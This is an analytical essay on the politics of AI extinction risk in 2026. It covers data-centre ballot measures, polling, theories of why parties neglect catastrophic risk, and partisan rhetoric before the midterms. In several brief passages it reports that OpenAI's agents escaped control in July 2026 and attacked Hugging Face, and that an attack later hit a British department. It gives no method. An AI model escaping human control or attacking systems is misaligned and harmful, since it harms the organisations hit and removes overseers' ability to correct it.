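Most successful measures were not complete bans. Many applied only above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts, and one in Maine lasted 180 days. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) therefore overstated the results when it said that voters either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counted at least six places that voted specifically for a ban, although its title says all 10 states did.

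Across all the measures, 77 percent of voters rejected data-centre development, according to Mother Jones. The Ohio city of Trenton passed its limit with 80 percent of the vote, and Perry passed restrictions with 87 percent. These places are not representative of the country, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which people organise where they already object to a project. National polls show widespread but weaker opposition. In the NBC exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, as did 65 percent of adults in an August survey.

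### Why people oppose data centres

The August survey is more useful than most because respondents explained their opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that, in a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults, 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities.

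| Reason given | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Effects on quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Broad distrust of AI or its industry | 13% |
| Higher electricity and water bills | 10% |

Among the reasons for opposing data centres, only distrust of AI could easily include a fear of extinction. The one remark the researchers quoted from that group was a wish for better regulation and proof of safety before any massive deployment. This could equally refer to a rogue superintelligence or to unreliable chatbots. Fear of extinction therefore probably explains only a small part of the opposition to data centres.

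Campaigners' comments after the election support the same conclusion. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, had good reason to present the votes as a verdict on superintelligence, but he told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stood for lost jobs, rising energy prices and the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs".

People connect data centres with AI. CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed data centres in their communities, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. A local vote on a data centre may be the only chance many people have to express a view about AI in general. Safety campaigners could reasonably treat opponents of data centres as a possible audience, but it would be a mistake to assume they are already supporters.

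### Whether the issue changed votes

In August, 48 percent of those who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25 percent for the Republican. Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres, but opposition was still associated with planning to vote Democratic after the survey researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics.

The adjustment strengthens the finding but cannot show which came first. A voter might have chosen a Democrat because of data centres, or might have disliked Trump and then turned against a policy he promoted. Anger about the cost of living could also have produced both views, and recording voters' party and ideology would not fully capture it.

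CBS's exit poll suggests that opposition to data centres had a limited effect on how Republicans voted. Most of them opposed a data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. They could reject a project in a local ballot measure without abandoning their party. In a close race, however, a few voters who do abandon it can change the result. Nearly six in ten adults told Pew they thought less of politicians who supported data centres near their homes, although many of them would never have voted for such a politician anyway.

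### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of campaigns about existential risk often say the campaigns draw attention away from harms AI already causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides this objection into separate claims. One is that talk of existential risk creates hype and investment. But the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. Even if the talk created the hype, critics would still have to show that the hype made people neglect present harms.

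The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts people from the harms AI already causes. In three online survey experiments, a total of 10,800 participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic dangers, immediate harms or benefits. Those who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

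This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. A politician who warns of extinction probably won't make listeners stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs. But participants could rate both concerns highly, whereas a party has to decide which bill gets parliamentary time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly says that the experiments don't settle questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A stricter test would give participants 100 points to divide among several dangers, so that more for extinction meant less for something else.

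The experiments also measured concern rather than votes. Reading a headline about catastrophe might make someone more worried without making them more likely to support a party that promised to prevent it.

### Testing candidates' policies and party leaders' influence

To measure how a candidate's AI policy affects votes, researchers can ask people to choose between two invented candidates whose features they assign at random. One might be a Republican who supports compulsory safety tests and lower taxes, and the other a Democrat who opposes the tests and wants cheaper healthcare. After thousands of choices, the effect of the AI policy is a simple difference:

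effect = share choosing candidates who support the tests − share choosing candidates who oppose them

If the shares were 54 and 46 percent, the effect would be 8 percentage points. Because every other feature is assigned at random, candidates who support the tests are, on average, no more Democratic and no better liked than those who oppose them. The August survey could not rule out such differences for data centres.

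Researchers must also vary the policy's stated purpose, because "safety tests to prevent human extinction", "safety tests to protect children" and "safety tests to protect jobs" might have very different effects. A study that used only the words "safety tests" would leave the same uncertainty as the NBC exit poll. Researchers also need to include issues such as healthcare and prices, since a policy that looks popular on its own may hardly matter to voters when they weigh it against those issues.

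Party leaders may influence what voters think. An experiment could test this by telling a random half of Republicans that Trump calls AI takeover a hoax, telling the rest nothing, and then asking everyone how dangerous AI is. Many Republicans would already know his view, so the experiment could understate his influence.

Ordinary polls show that a leader's influence has limits. Trump said before the election that Americans who wanted to live in "squalor" should do without a data centre, yet a majority of Republicans opposed having one. He may still have softened their opposition, which was 24 points lower than Democrats', but polls can't establish this without a comparison group of people who never heard him.

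A politician's claims may sway voters more on the risk of losing control of AI than on data centres. People can hear a data centre and read their electricity bills, so they have some evidence of their own. Most voters can't check whether an AI system might escape human control, so they have to rely on somebody they trust.

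## Why parties neglect the risk

Before September 2026 most parties said little about extinction or loss of control, although many of their voters were uneasy about AI. Possible reasons include short terms of office, the way parties compete, brief public attention, and the fact that the benefits of reducing the risk spill across borders. Parties may also depend too much on the AI industry, or be waiting for experts to agree. Some critics think parties were right to neglect the risk. Most of the research concerns floods, pensions and climate change, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork.

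### Short terms and invisible success

A government pays for preventing a catastrophe immediately, and if it succeeds, voters see nothing happen. They could learn little from that result. In a hypothetical example, a catastrophe that humanity would survive has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a safety law would cut this to 0.5 percent. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

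| Period | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1% | 0.5% |
| One four-year term | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| A century | 63% | 39% |

Suppose a law would cut the risk of a catastrophe during a four-year term from about 4% to about 2%. In about 96 terms out of 100, there would be no catastrophe with or without the law, and in about two there would be one either way. The law would prevent a catastrophe in only about two terms, and even then voters would see four uneventful years and could not tell that the law was responsible. The law would be very valuable over a century, but governments seek re-election on the results of a single term.

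*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether American voters reward prevention. It compared votes for the president's party in more than 3,000 counties at the five elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters in the same counties. It controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but on average it gained nothing from spending on preparedness, such as flood protection.

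From 1985 to 2004, the U.S. federal government spent about $3 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages, so additional projects might prevent less damage per dollar.

Relief mostly reached people as direct payments, whereas preparedness paid for things communities shared. Voters may therefore have been rewarding payments to themselves rather than relief in general. Relief is also impossible after human extinction, so a party that neglects that risk is not saving its effort for a more popular response later.

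Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about preventing disasters. In 2021 they asked 2,932 American adults whether the government should put prevention or relief first. Sixty-nine percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention, and hearing arguments for relief barely narrowed the gap. Respondents favoured an imaginary governor who had spent more on prevention over one who had spent more on relief.

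The two studies are compatible if voters want prevention but don't notice when they get it. Gilens and colleagues told respondents what the governor had done, whereas a real voter may never hear about a stronger flood wall. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study that attributed opposition to preparedness to missing or mistaken information rather than to a lack of experience with disasters. Politicians may be misinformed too. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A party that publicised its work on prevention might therefore win more votes than its leaders expect.

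### When governments do invest for the long term

Elected governments do sometimes accept costs now for benefits much later. In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs (2011) studied pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to find out when they do, and identified three hurdles. First, politicians who impose the costs take an electoral risk because voters have limited attention. Second, long-term effects are hard to predict. Third, organised interests often prefer to take from each other now rather than agree to a deal that brings benefits later.

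Rules for frontier AI face all three hurdles, but prediction is probably harder than it is for pensions. Ministers know roughly how many people will retire in 2050, but they don't know how likely an AI system is to escape control, or how much a particular test would reduce that chance.

*The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism* (Ogami, 2024) found mixed evidence that politicians avoid costly long-term policies most just before an election, as they should if short terms were the whole explanation. Democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years, but members of the US House are more likely to support environmental bills before an election than at other times. Studies of several countries also suggest that politicians invest more in the future when they feel sure of keeping their seats. A large majority in parliament does not guarantee that confidence, which may help explain why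 Labour did not use its majority to pass the frontier AI law it had promised.

Electoral systems may matter as well. In rich democracies, *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* links long-term climate policy with proportional representation and with regular bargaining between government and industry. Proportional representation makes politicians less likely to lose their seats, and bargaining lets governments compensate those who lose from a policy. The European Parliament, which is elected by proportional representation and passed the AI Act, fits this pattern. But New Zealand has used proportional representation since 1996, and its parties showed little interest in catastrophic risk in 2023.

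Short terms in office don't easily explain the neglect on their own, because many parties campaign on climate change even though much of the benefit of cutting emissions will arrive after today's ministers have retired. In New Zealand, every party except National mentioned climate change in reply to the Public Health Communication Centre's questions, but none expressed concern about out-of-control AI. Voters can already see floods and heatwaves, and green parties and campaign groups have worked on climate change for decades. Until recently, there was no visible damage to draw attention to the risk of AI takeover and no large movement campaigning to prevent it.

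*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) offers a different reason for short-sightedness: a greater danger of extinction makes people value the distant future less, which weakens their incentive to prevent extinction. People who expect to die may still invest for their children, but extinction would kill the children too. This is a theoretical result, and it is hard to find politicians who reason this way. It also applies best to investments that take a long time to work, because if the danger is a few years away, a measure that works quickly benefits even very impatient people.

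### Benefits that the whole world shares

When one country reduces the risk of human extinction, everybody benefits, including people in countries that did nothing. Economists call this a global public good. Each government has reason to leave prevention to others, and if all of them do, the world gets too little of it.

Andrew Leigh, a junior minister in Australia's Labor government and a former economics professor, applied this reasoning to AI and bioterrorism in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, May 2026). He added that future generations have the most to lose but cannot vote, sue or pay anyone to protect them. Private developers profit from making AI more capable, while much of the benefit of their safety work goes to rivals and people not yet born. Five months before the lecture, Leigh's government had chosen to rely mainly on existing laws for AI.

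The public-good argument works better for small countries than for large ones. Governments often value safety by asking what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. If people would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 risk, a regulator values each death prevented at $10 million. Suppose an international safety programme cost $500 billion and reduced everyone's risk of dying over the next decade by one in 1,000.

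| Country | Population | Expected deaths prevented there | Value to that country |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | 340,000 | $3.4 trillion |
| New Zealand | 5 million | 5,000 | $50 billion |

These figures are invented, apart from the rounded populations. The United States would gain almost seven times what it spent, even counting only American lives. New Zealand would lose heavily if it paid alone, although each New Zealander would gain as much safety as each American.

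Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use this kind of reasoning to argue that the American government spends too little. They start with Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent and constant, the combined risk is about 1.85 percent per decade. Shulman and Thornley then allow for survivors and for people who would die of other causes, which leaves an American with about a 1 percent chance of being killed in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The AI estimate accounts for more than half of the total, and they concede that it is the most speculative of the three.

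If the American risk is anywhere near that high, free-riding cannot justify neglect in Washington. Rivalry is a better excuse, because an American pause might achieve little if a Chinese company carried on. Shulman and Thornley warn that competing firms and nations may cut corners on safety. They also point out that the developer who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release a dangerous system, so one overconfident company could undo the caution of all the others.

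But rivalry is a stronger objection to a pause than to tests or incident reports, which let development continue. Many parties ignored these less restrictive measures too. Europe and California acted without waiting for the rest of the world. The EU's rules cover any company that offers its models there, so a large market can influence foreign developers without a treaty.

### How parties compete

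In *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), the political scientist Donald Stokes distinguished position issues, on which parties take opposing sides, from valence issues, on which everyone wants the same result. Taxation is usually a position issue, while corruption is a valence issue because no party campaigns for more of it. On valence issues, parties compete over who can be trusted to deliver the result.

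Preventing human extinction looks like a perfect valence issue, one on which voters share the same goal. A party cannot distinguish itself by supporting that goal, so it has to persuade voters that it would be better than its rivals at achieving it. But no party has a record of controlling advanced AI, and voters would have no easy way to judge one.

John Petrocik developed the idea of issue ownership in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996), arguing that American candidates try to make elections about the problems their party has a reputation for handling well. Democrats prefer to talk about social welfare and Republicans about taxes and defence. A candidate who talks about AI risk instead of one of these subjects gives up a known advantage for an uncertain one. This would explain why both parties gave AI so little of their 2024 platforms, but it cannot explain why AI was so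 prominent in Alex Bores's campaign, because his reputation on the issue came from his own RAISE Act and not from his party.

AI risk is only partly a valence issue, meaning one on which people share the same goal. People may agree that extinction would be bad but disagree about the remedy, or about whether the danger exists at all, as Trump's talk of a hoax shows. When one politician wants a ban and another wants voluntary tests, voters can choose between positions, and parties have more reason to discuss the risk.

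Large parties may avoid the subject for fear of dividing their own supporters. In *Political Entrepreneurs* (2020), Catherine De Vries and Sara Hobolt compare European parties with companies in a market. Parties that have governed defend their share of the vote by sticking to established issues. Challengers, which have never held power, look for neglected issues that could split a governing party or coalition. Green parties did this with the environment, and radical-right parties with immigration and European integration.

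AI could split several governing parties. Labour wants both data centres and binding rules, and the Republicans Josh Hawley and Donald Trump disagree about regulation. But few challenger parties tried to exploit these divisions before 2026. In Britain, neither the Greens nor Reform UK campaigned on the risk of losing control of AI in 2024. De Vries and Hobolt's theory explains why large parties were cautious better than it explains why small ones were silent. Perhaps too few voters cared about the risk for a challenger to gain from raising it.

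The politicians who did raise extreme risk often belonged to large parties but held no government post, as with Hawley, Alex Sobel and Lord Fairfax. They could therefore take up a neglected cause without committing their leaders. This may be more common in countries such as Britain and the United States, where new parties struggle to win seats.

Ogami mentions a study of manifestos in rich democracies, which found that the more likely a party was to enter government, the more of its manifesto it gave to long-term investment in technology and infrastructure. This complicates the contrast between challengers and large parties, since large parties will discuss the distant future when they can promise to build something. The British Conservatives' £1.5 billion for computing clusters fits this pattern.

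### Alarm and fading interest

The economist Anthony Downs described how the public gains and loses interest in a problem in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). Experts may worry about a problem for years while most people ignore it. A dramatic event then causes alarm, along with optimism that society can solve the problem quickly. As people learn what a solution would cost, they become discouraged, bored or frightened, and another issue replaces it. The problem then gets less attention than at the peak, but usually more than it had before the event.

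Downs thought public attention to a problem was most likely to fade when the problem hurts only a minority, arises from something that benefits many people, and is no longer exciting to watch. AI met most of these conditions before 2026. Millions of people used it, few had suffered serious harm, and news organisations had no images of the danger from superintelligence to show.

The first wave of concern about extinction followed Downs's pattern quite closely. The Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023 and the Bletchley summit that November attracted worldwide attention, but the manifestos of 2024 barely mentioned the subject. Downs also expected organisations founded at the height of alarm to survive the loss of interest. Britain's AI Security Institute did, and its letter in November 2026 helped revive interest in the subject.

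The evidence is incomplete without a count of how often legislators mentioned extinction. Discussion of AI as a whole did not fade, so if attention to extreme risk faded, it did so while politicians were talking more about jobs and growth.

Organised groups can keep an issue on the political agenda after news coverage fades. The political scientist Drezner argues that few such groups form around existential risk because the danger seems distant and nobody in particular is responsible for it, so wealthy people willing to spend money on it have unusual influence. He wrote this as a criticism of the billionaires who fund the field, but it also helps explain why so many parliamentary debates on superintelligence began with a campaign group. Without ControlAI and PauseAI, British parties might have neglected the subject for longer.

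### Dependence on the AI industry

Donors can put pressure on politicians, but governments may favour an industry even when it donates nothing. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that elected governments need companies to invest, because voters punish them for unemployment and slow growth. A minister who worries about losing a company's next factory may therefore favour the company without being threatened.

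This could explain why Labour's ministers kept promising not to stifle innovation, but not why California passed a binding law despite having more to lose than most. The argument is hard to test because a minister may also sincerely believe a rule would do more harm than good.

Ogami describes research on the American oil industry that suggests elections limit corporate influence. House members who received large contributions from oil and gas companies usually voted against environmental bills, but became more likely to support them as an election approached. If AI politics works the same way, industry will have more influence on details that voters never hear about, such as the exact threshold for testing a model, than on a question that dominates the news.

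Large AI developers might even support compulsory tests that their smaller rivals would also have to pay for. Such tests would carry the same risk of regulatory capture as DNA screening.

### When experts disagree

A politician who wants to ignore AI takeover can easily find an expert who considers it unlikely. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment at 5 percent. They admit that answers to a similar earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in wording. Other researchers consider the risk close to zero.

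Ogami cites scholars who think people resist long-term policies mainly because they doubt that the policies will work or that governments will keep their promises, rather than because they are impatient. A party proposing AI safety rules has to convince voters that the danger is real, that the rules would reduce it, and that the next government would keep them.

Parties and governments may not act on a risk even when experts agree it is serious. Experts don't dispute that a large nuclear war would be a disaster, yet none of the five New Zealand parties expressed concern about one. Leigh noted that many rich countries lacked protective equipment and tests when Covid-19 arrived, even though SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika had all shown that new outbreaks could spread.

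Disagreement about the odds is also a weak reason to do nothing when the stakes are so high. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much a society should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. It finds that even at the low odds given by Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts the warnings, the society should give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year. The exact figure depends on debatable assumptions, including how fast AI would make the economy grow. The model also assumes that spending money can make AI safe, which nobody has yet shown for superintelligence.

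### The case that neglect is justified

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated systems, thinks politicians pay too much attention to superintelligence. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), it accepts that AI carries long-term risks but objects to the attention and money given to a hypothetical technology when existing systems already discriminate, influence elections and consume natural resources.

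Loi and colleagues argue that warnings about superintelligence start by assuming it is coming. Once people accept this, they ask how to make such a system safe and stop asking whether anyone should build it. Loi and colleagues also doubt the probabilities given for the risk. We can estimate a coin's odds by tossing it many times, but we can't observe thousands of civilisations building superintelligence. Surveys of AI scientists therefore collect personal opinions, and averaging them can make the result look more scientific than it is.

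Loi and colleagues mainly criticize longtermism, which they define as the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today. If trillions of people might live in the future, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction appears to outweigh any benefit to people alive now. Loi and colleagues think this arithmetic disregards human rights, which are not quantities that a government can trade against each other. They also suspect that longtermism suits AI companies, because a danger in the distant future does not threaten current profits.

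Some argue that present harms could lead to a global disaster. Violations of human rights may weaken democracy, and weak democracies may be unable to cooperate against a serious threat. On this view, a party that strengthens courts, regulators and elections is addressing existential risk even if it never uses the term.

The objection to longtermism is persuasive, but the case for prevention does not depend on longtermism. Shulman and Thornley reject it as a basis for government policy for a similar reason, since it could require extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept them. They argue that governments should do much more even if future generations do not matter, because a catastrophe could kill billions of people alive today. Leigh cites calculations by the economist Charles Jones in which spending 1 percent of national income a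 year on AI risk can be worthwhile even when only people alive today are counted.

Uncertain probabilities do not favour inaction either. Governments plan for nuclear war without enough past cases to estimate how likely it is. If nobody can reliably estimate the chance of AI takeover, it might be higher than Ord thinks as well as lower. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 made one part of the takeover scenario less speculative, although it did not show that AI could kill everyone.

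The claim that warnings of extinction suit the industry is only partly true. A company may benefit from vague talk about a powerful future technology, but not from the laws some politicians now propose. The Sanders–Casar bill could dissolve companies, and Sobel's could send their staff to prison for life. Leading the Future probably would not have spent millions of dollars against Bores if its donors had nothing to lose from regulation of extreme risk. Campaigners for a ban also do not assume that superintelligence is inevitable, since they want to prevent it.

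AlgorithmWatch makes a stronger argument when it says that attention is limited, because parliamentary time is scarce even if voters can worry about both kinds of harm. Some measures would help with both, since independent audits, incident reports and access for regulators could reveal discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities. But a ban on training systems above a certain size would do little for someone wrongly refused a loan by today's software.

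A focus on accountability for current uses of AI does not explain why parties neglected extinction risk, even if it would justify the neglect. If parties had set extinction aside to concentrate on accountability, the countries that ignored extinction risk should have passed strong laws on current uses. In Britain, Labour introduced no general AI law on either current uses or extinction risk. In the United States, Trump repealed an order that covered both civil rights and the most powerful models. The EU did the most about ordinary uses, and it also regulated frontier models.

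### What explains the rise in autumn 2026

The sharp rise in attention in September 2026 is a rough test of the explanations, since they all existed beforehand. The test is only rough because it is easy to decide in hindsight what a theory should have predicted.

| Explanation | What it would lead one to expect | What happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short terms | Little action before a visible harm, then cheap measures first | A rise after the July attack; mostly voluntary schemes and proposals |
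| Global benefits | Calls for treaties, but no sudden change | Calls for treaties, after a sudden change |
| Party competition | Outsiders act first and leaders follow | Sanders and Sobel before Burnham, but Thune and von der Leyen also moved in September |
| Attention | Sudden alarm, then declining interest | Sudden alarm; too early to judge a decline |
| Dependence on industry | Little movement while companies object | A rise as company leaders asked for a slower pace |
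| Expert disagreement | A rise when credible experts speak with one voice | A rise after warnings from inside AI companies |

Downs's theory fits the suddenness of the change best. Short terms of office and the global benefits of safety can't explain the timing, because both were the same in June and September. They do better at explaining what governments chose. The White House Accord and Burnham's proposed compact required little of their governments at first, and neither forces a company to stop training a dangerous model.

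It is less clear which event caused the alarm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but political interest rose most in September, when Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Dario Amodei issued their warnings. This suggests that it took insiders to make politicians take the attack seriously. The warnings were unusually credible because they seemed to go against the commercial interests of the insiders' employers, although critics suspected Amodei of other motives. The delay may also have been due to the long August breaks in Congress and the British Parliament, which gave many legislators little chance to respond sooner.

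The bills also took longer to prepare than the alarm took to spread. ControlAI had a draft of Sobel's bill by May, and Sanders and Casar announced their ban on 3 September, before Amodei's essay. The political scientist John Kingdon described in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) how advocates keep a solution ready, sometimes for years, until an event makes politicians look for one. His account explains why such detailed proposals appeared so quickly, which a theory of attention alone does not.

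A second wave in Britain strengthens the case that visible harm and expert warnings lead parties to address the risk. Burnham named loss of control as a danger within days of the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the AI Security Institute's letter. But the attack and the letter came so close together that nobody can separate their effects. Cases with only one of the two, such as a serious incident that experts dismiss or a united expert warning in a year without a serious incident, would be more informative.

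Downs would expect interest to fall once voters learn what they would give up if AI advanced more slowly. House Democrats left AI out of their first votes, but they might have done so even at the height of the alarm, so this is not clear evidence of a decline. If interest does fade, Burnham's new Cabinet committee and the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House may outlast it, as the AI Security Institute outlasted the alarm of 2023.

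## How parties use the risk against their opponents

In the two months before the November 2026 midterms, President Trump called AI takeover a hoax, while Democrats accused him of leaving the country unprotected against it. Both messages could win votes. Instrumental use means raising or denying a risk mainly to gain an advantage over opponents. It is hard to tell whether that is the main motive, because a politician can believe a warning and also notice that it embarrasses the other side.

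### Three tests of motive

Sincere and cynical politicians often behave alike. Someone who really feared extinction would want to warn voters just before an election, when they are paying attention, and so would someone who only wanted their votes. Private messages or memoirs may settle a few cases years later. Until then, three questions provide indirect evidence:

1. Did the speaker hold the view before it paid?
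2. Does it cost the speaker anything, such as donors, allies or votes?
3. Does the speaker act on it in office?

Any of these questions can mislead. A politician who first spoke about extinction in September 2026 may have been reacting to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July. A view that annoys donors may win more voters than it loses. Asking whether politicians have acted on their view is little use for those in opposition, who have few chances to act. It also doesn't help to distinguish politicians who deny the risk from those who are indifferent to it, since both would mostly do nothing.

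Politicians' motives also do not show whether the danger is real, because a politician can warn of a real danger for cynical reasons or sincerely deny that it exists.

### Trump's "hoax"

When a reporter suggested on Sunday 13 September that Trump was playing down fears about AI, he denied it and said AI would be "more good than bad, by a lot", according to The Daily Beast's *Rising Dem Star Gives Damning One-Word Verdict on Trump*. The next day, in posts reprinted in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he wrote that fear of AI destroying humanity was no different from the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and called himself "the Hoax Buster". A supporter who already thought those investigations were frauds could reject the warnings without knowing anything about AI.

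Trump also linked the AI warnings to climate change, writing that the people who said AI would destroy the world were the same people who had said climate change would. In a later post, quoted in Truthout's *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears*, he gave their earlier prediction as "We'll all be dead in twelve years". Climate scientists had not predicted this. In 2018 the United Nations' climate panel said that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting emissions nearly in half within about twelve years. The warnings of September 2026 also came mostly from people who build AI, few of whom were known as climate campaigners.

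The conservative writer at RedState made a better version of the argument, saying that people who predict doom are usually wrong. That is a fair reason to doubt an ordinary forecast, but it is weaker against a forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to record that the forecast was right.

Trump also claimed that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. The Los Angeles Times reported this as an accusation that China was behind the backlash, but in the words it quoted, he claimed only that China benefits. He came closer to accusing someone when he wrote that the critics were "working for people" who did not have America's best interests in mind, but he did not name those people or offer evidence. China's foreign ministry responded to the American debate by complaining about "fearmongering".

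The Defense Department targeted effective altruism instead, in a graphic that promised "Americanism, not effective altruism". The American Conservative called the movement a "boogeyman" that the White House was trying out so that it could blame all doubts about AI on one coordinated group. The idea of such a group has some basis, since people in the movement have paid for a lot of AI safety work and helped finance candidates such as Carrick Flynn. But it doesn't explain why John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, was working on a bill against catastrophic risks that same week. The movement's funding of warnings about AI also doesn't show that the warnings are false.

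Vice President JD Vance was more dismissive of the people warning about AI than of the danger itself. He felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and thought their request might be "a Trojan horse". The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* took him to mean that large firms hoped for rules that would favour them over competitors. Trump, however, asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The two accounts conflict, because rules that helped the companies would not bankrupt them. And if the rules would ruin the companies, their leaders' support is a reason to think the leaders are sincere. Both accounts still work as attacks because each gives voters a reason to distrust the people giving the warning.

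The division between the parties' supporters predates Trump's posts. Earlier polling cited in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, suggests that Democrats had become more alarmed about AI over several years and Republicans less so.

### The Republican case without the hoax

Republicans have serious objections to new rules, and these do not depend on anyone having invented the danger. Mike Johnson, then the speaker of the House, said he supported guardrails but thought companies should police their own safety. He told CNN that if Congress rushed into regulation, "we will lose the race to China", according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Anita Chabria, a hostile columnist, accepted part of this argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI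 safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning*. She called China the one subject on which Trump had a fair point, because a superintelligence trained to favour authoritarian rule would be a disaster for free countries.

Like other arguments from rivalry, this one depends on the assumption that humans will control the system, and it is stronger against a moratorium than against inspections. But Johnson could reply that inspections also cause delay, and that nobody knows how large the American lead is.

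Distrust of AI companies is probably the strongest part of the case. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, they could slow down without anyone's permission. He accused them of wanting an exemption from competition law so they could form a cartel, and an approval process that would replace product liability. Under such a process, a company whose model caused a serious cyberattack might argue in court that the government had approved the model. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said at a hearing, "If you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't." Like Sacks, he opposed relaxing competition law for AI companies.

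The companies' conduct gave Sacks some support. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reported that, in mid-September, none of the companies backing a slower pace had named a model it would delay. Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models that month. The article also said that rules designed with the largest laboratories might burden their smaller competitors. However, Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and Sam Altman, citing safety, put off OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027.

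However, a company that follows Sacks's advice and slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. This is an honest reason for companies to ask for rules that bind everyone, but they could also use it as an excuse to form a cartel. A law could address the concern without allowing a cartel by requiring safety tests of all large developers while leaving competition law and liability in place.

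The third objection is about growth. Trump said AI and data centres would be a greater engine of economic development than oil or the internet, and complained that Google wanted to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" he wrote in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*. Chabria thought the short-term benefits to Trump were real. AI was supporting an otherwise weak economy, and many pension funds would soon hold shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so a fall in those companies' value could hurt ordinary savers. That is a reason both to write rules carefully and to fear a serious AI accident, which would hurt the same shares.

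### Democratic warnings before the midterms

Within a day of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, at least 22 elected leaders had responded to his post by calling for legislation. Most were Democrats, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026), a newsletter sympathetic to the party. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote that companies were racing to build "a death machine". On television that Sunday, Pete Buttigieg, a former transportation secretary, said AI "of course" posed a threat to humanity.

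At a fundraiser with Hakeem Jeffries, Barack Obama urged Democrats to put AI at the centre of their agenda, in Congress and on the campaign trail before the 2028 presidential primary. The next day, Hillary Clinton said AI was becoming "too dangerous" for partisanship. She praised Trump's first-term programme to speed up Covid vaccines and called for an AI commission that would work at the same pace. In the same interview, she told his government to "get off of the lies" and stop worrying about ballrooms. Clinton may have wanted cooperation, but such criticism would make Republicans less likely to agree.

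Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia made the most direct attack. At a campaign rally in Athens on 13 September, he said that a capable president would rush inspectors into AI laboratories, strengthen defences against bioterrorism, demand legislation and lead the world towards a treaty. "But President Trump is compromised," he said, as reported in AJC's *Jon Ossoff calls for inspectors at AI research labs amid industry fears* (2026). On television the next evening, he explained that the president's family had a financial stake in the industry through Donald Trump Jr., a partner in 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in AI. Ossoff thus turned a question about how to control AI into one about corruption, an issue he was already campaigning on.

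Two governors who may run for president criticized Washington and took measures of their own. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania called on 17 September for federal rules that would "prioritize safety above all else", including independent oversight of AI companies. Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order the following day and said on his podcast that Washington "needs to do its job".

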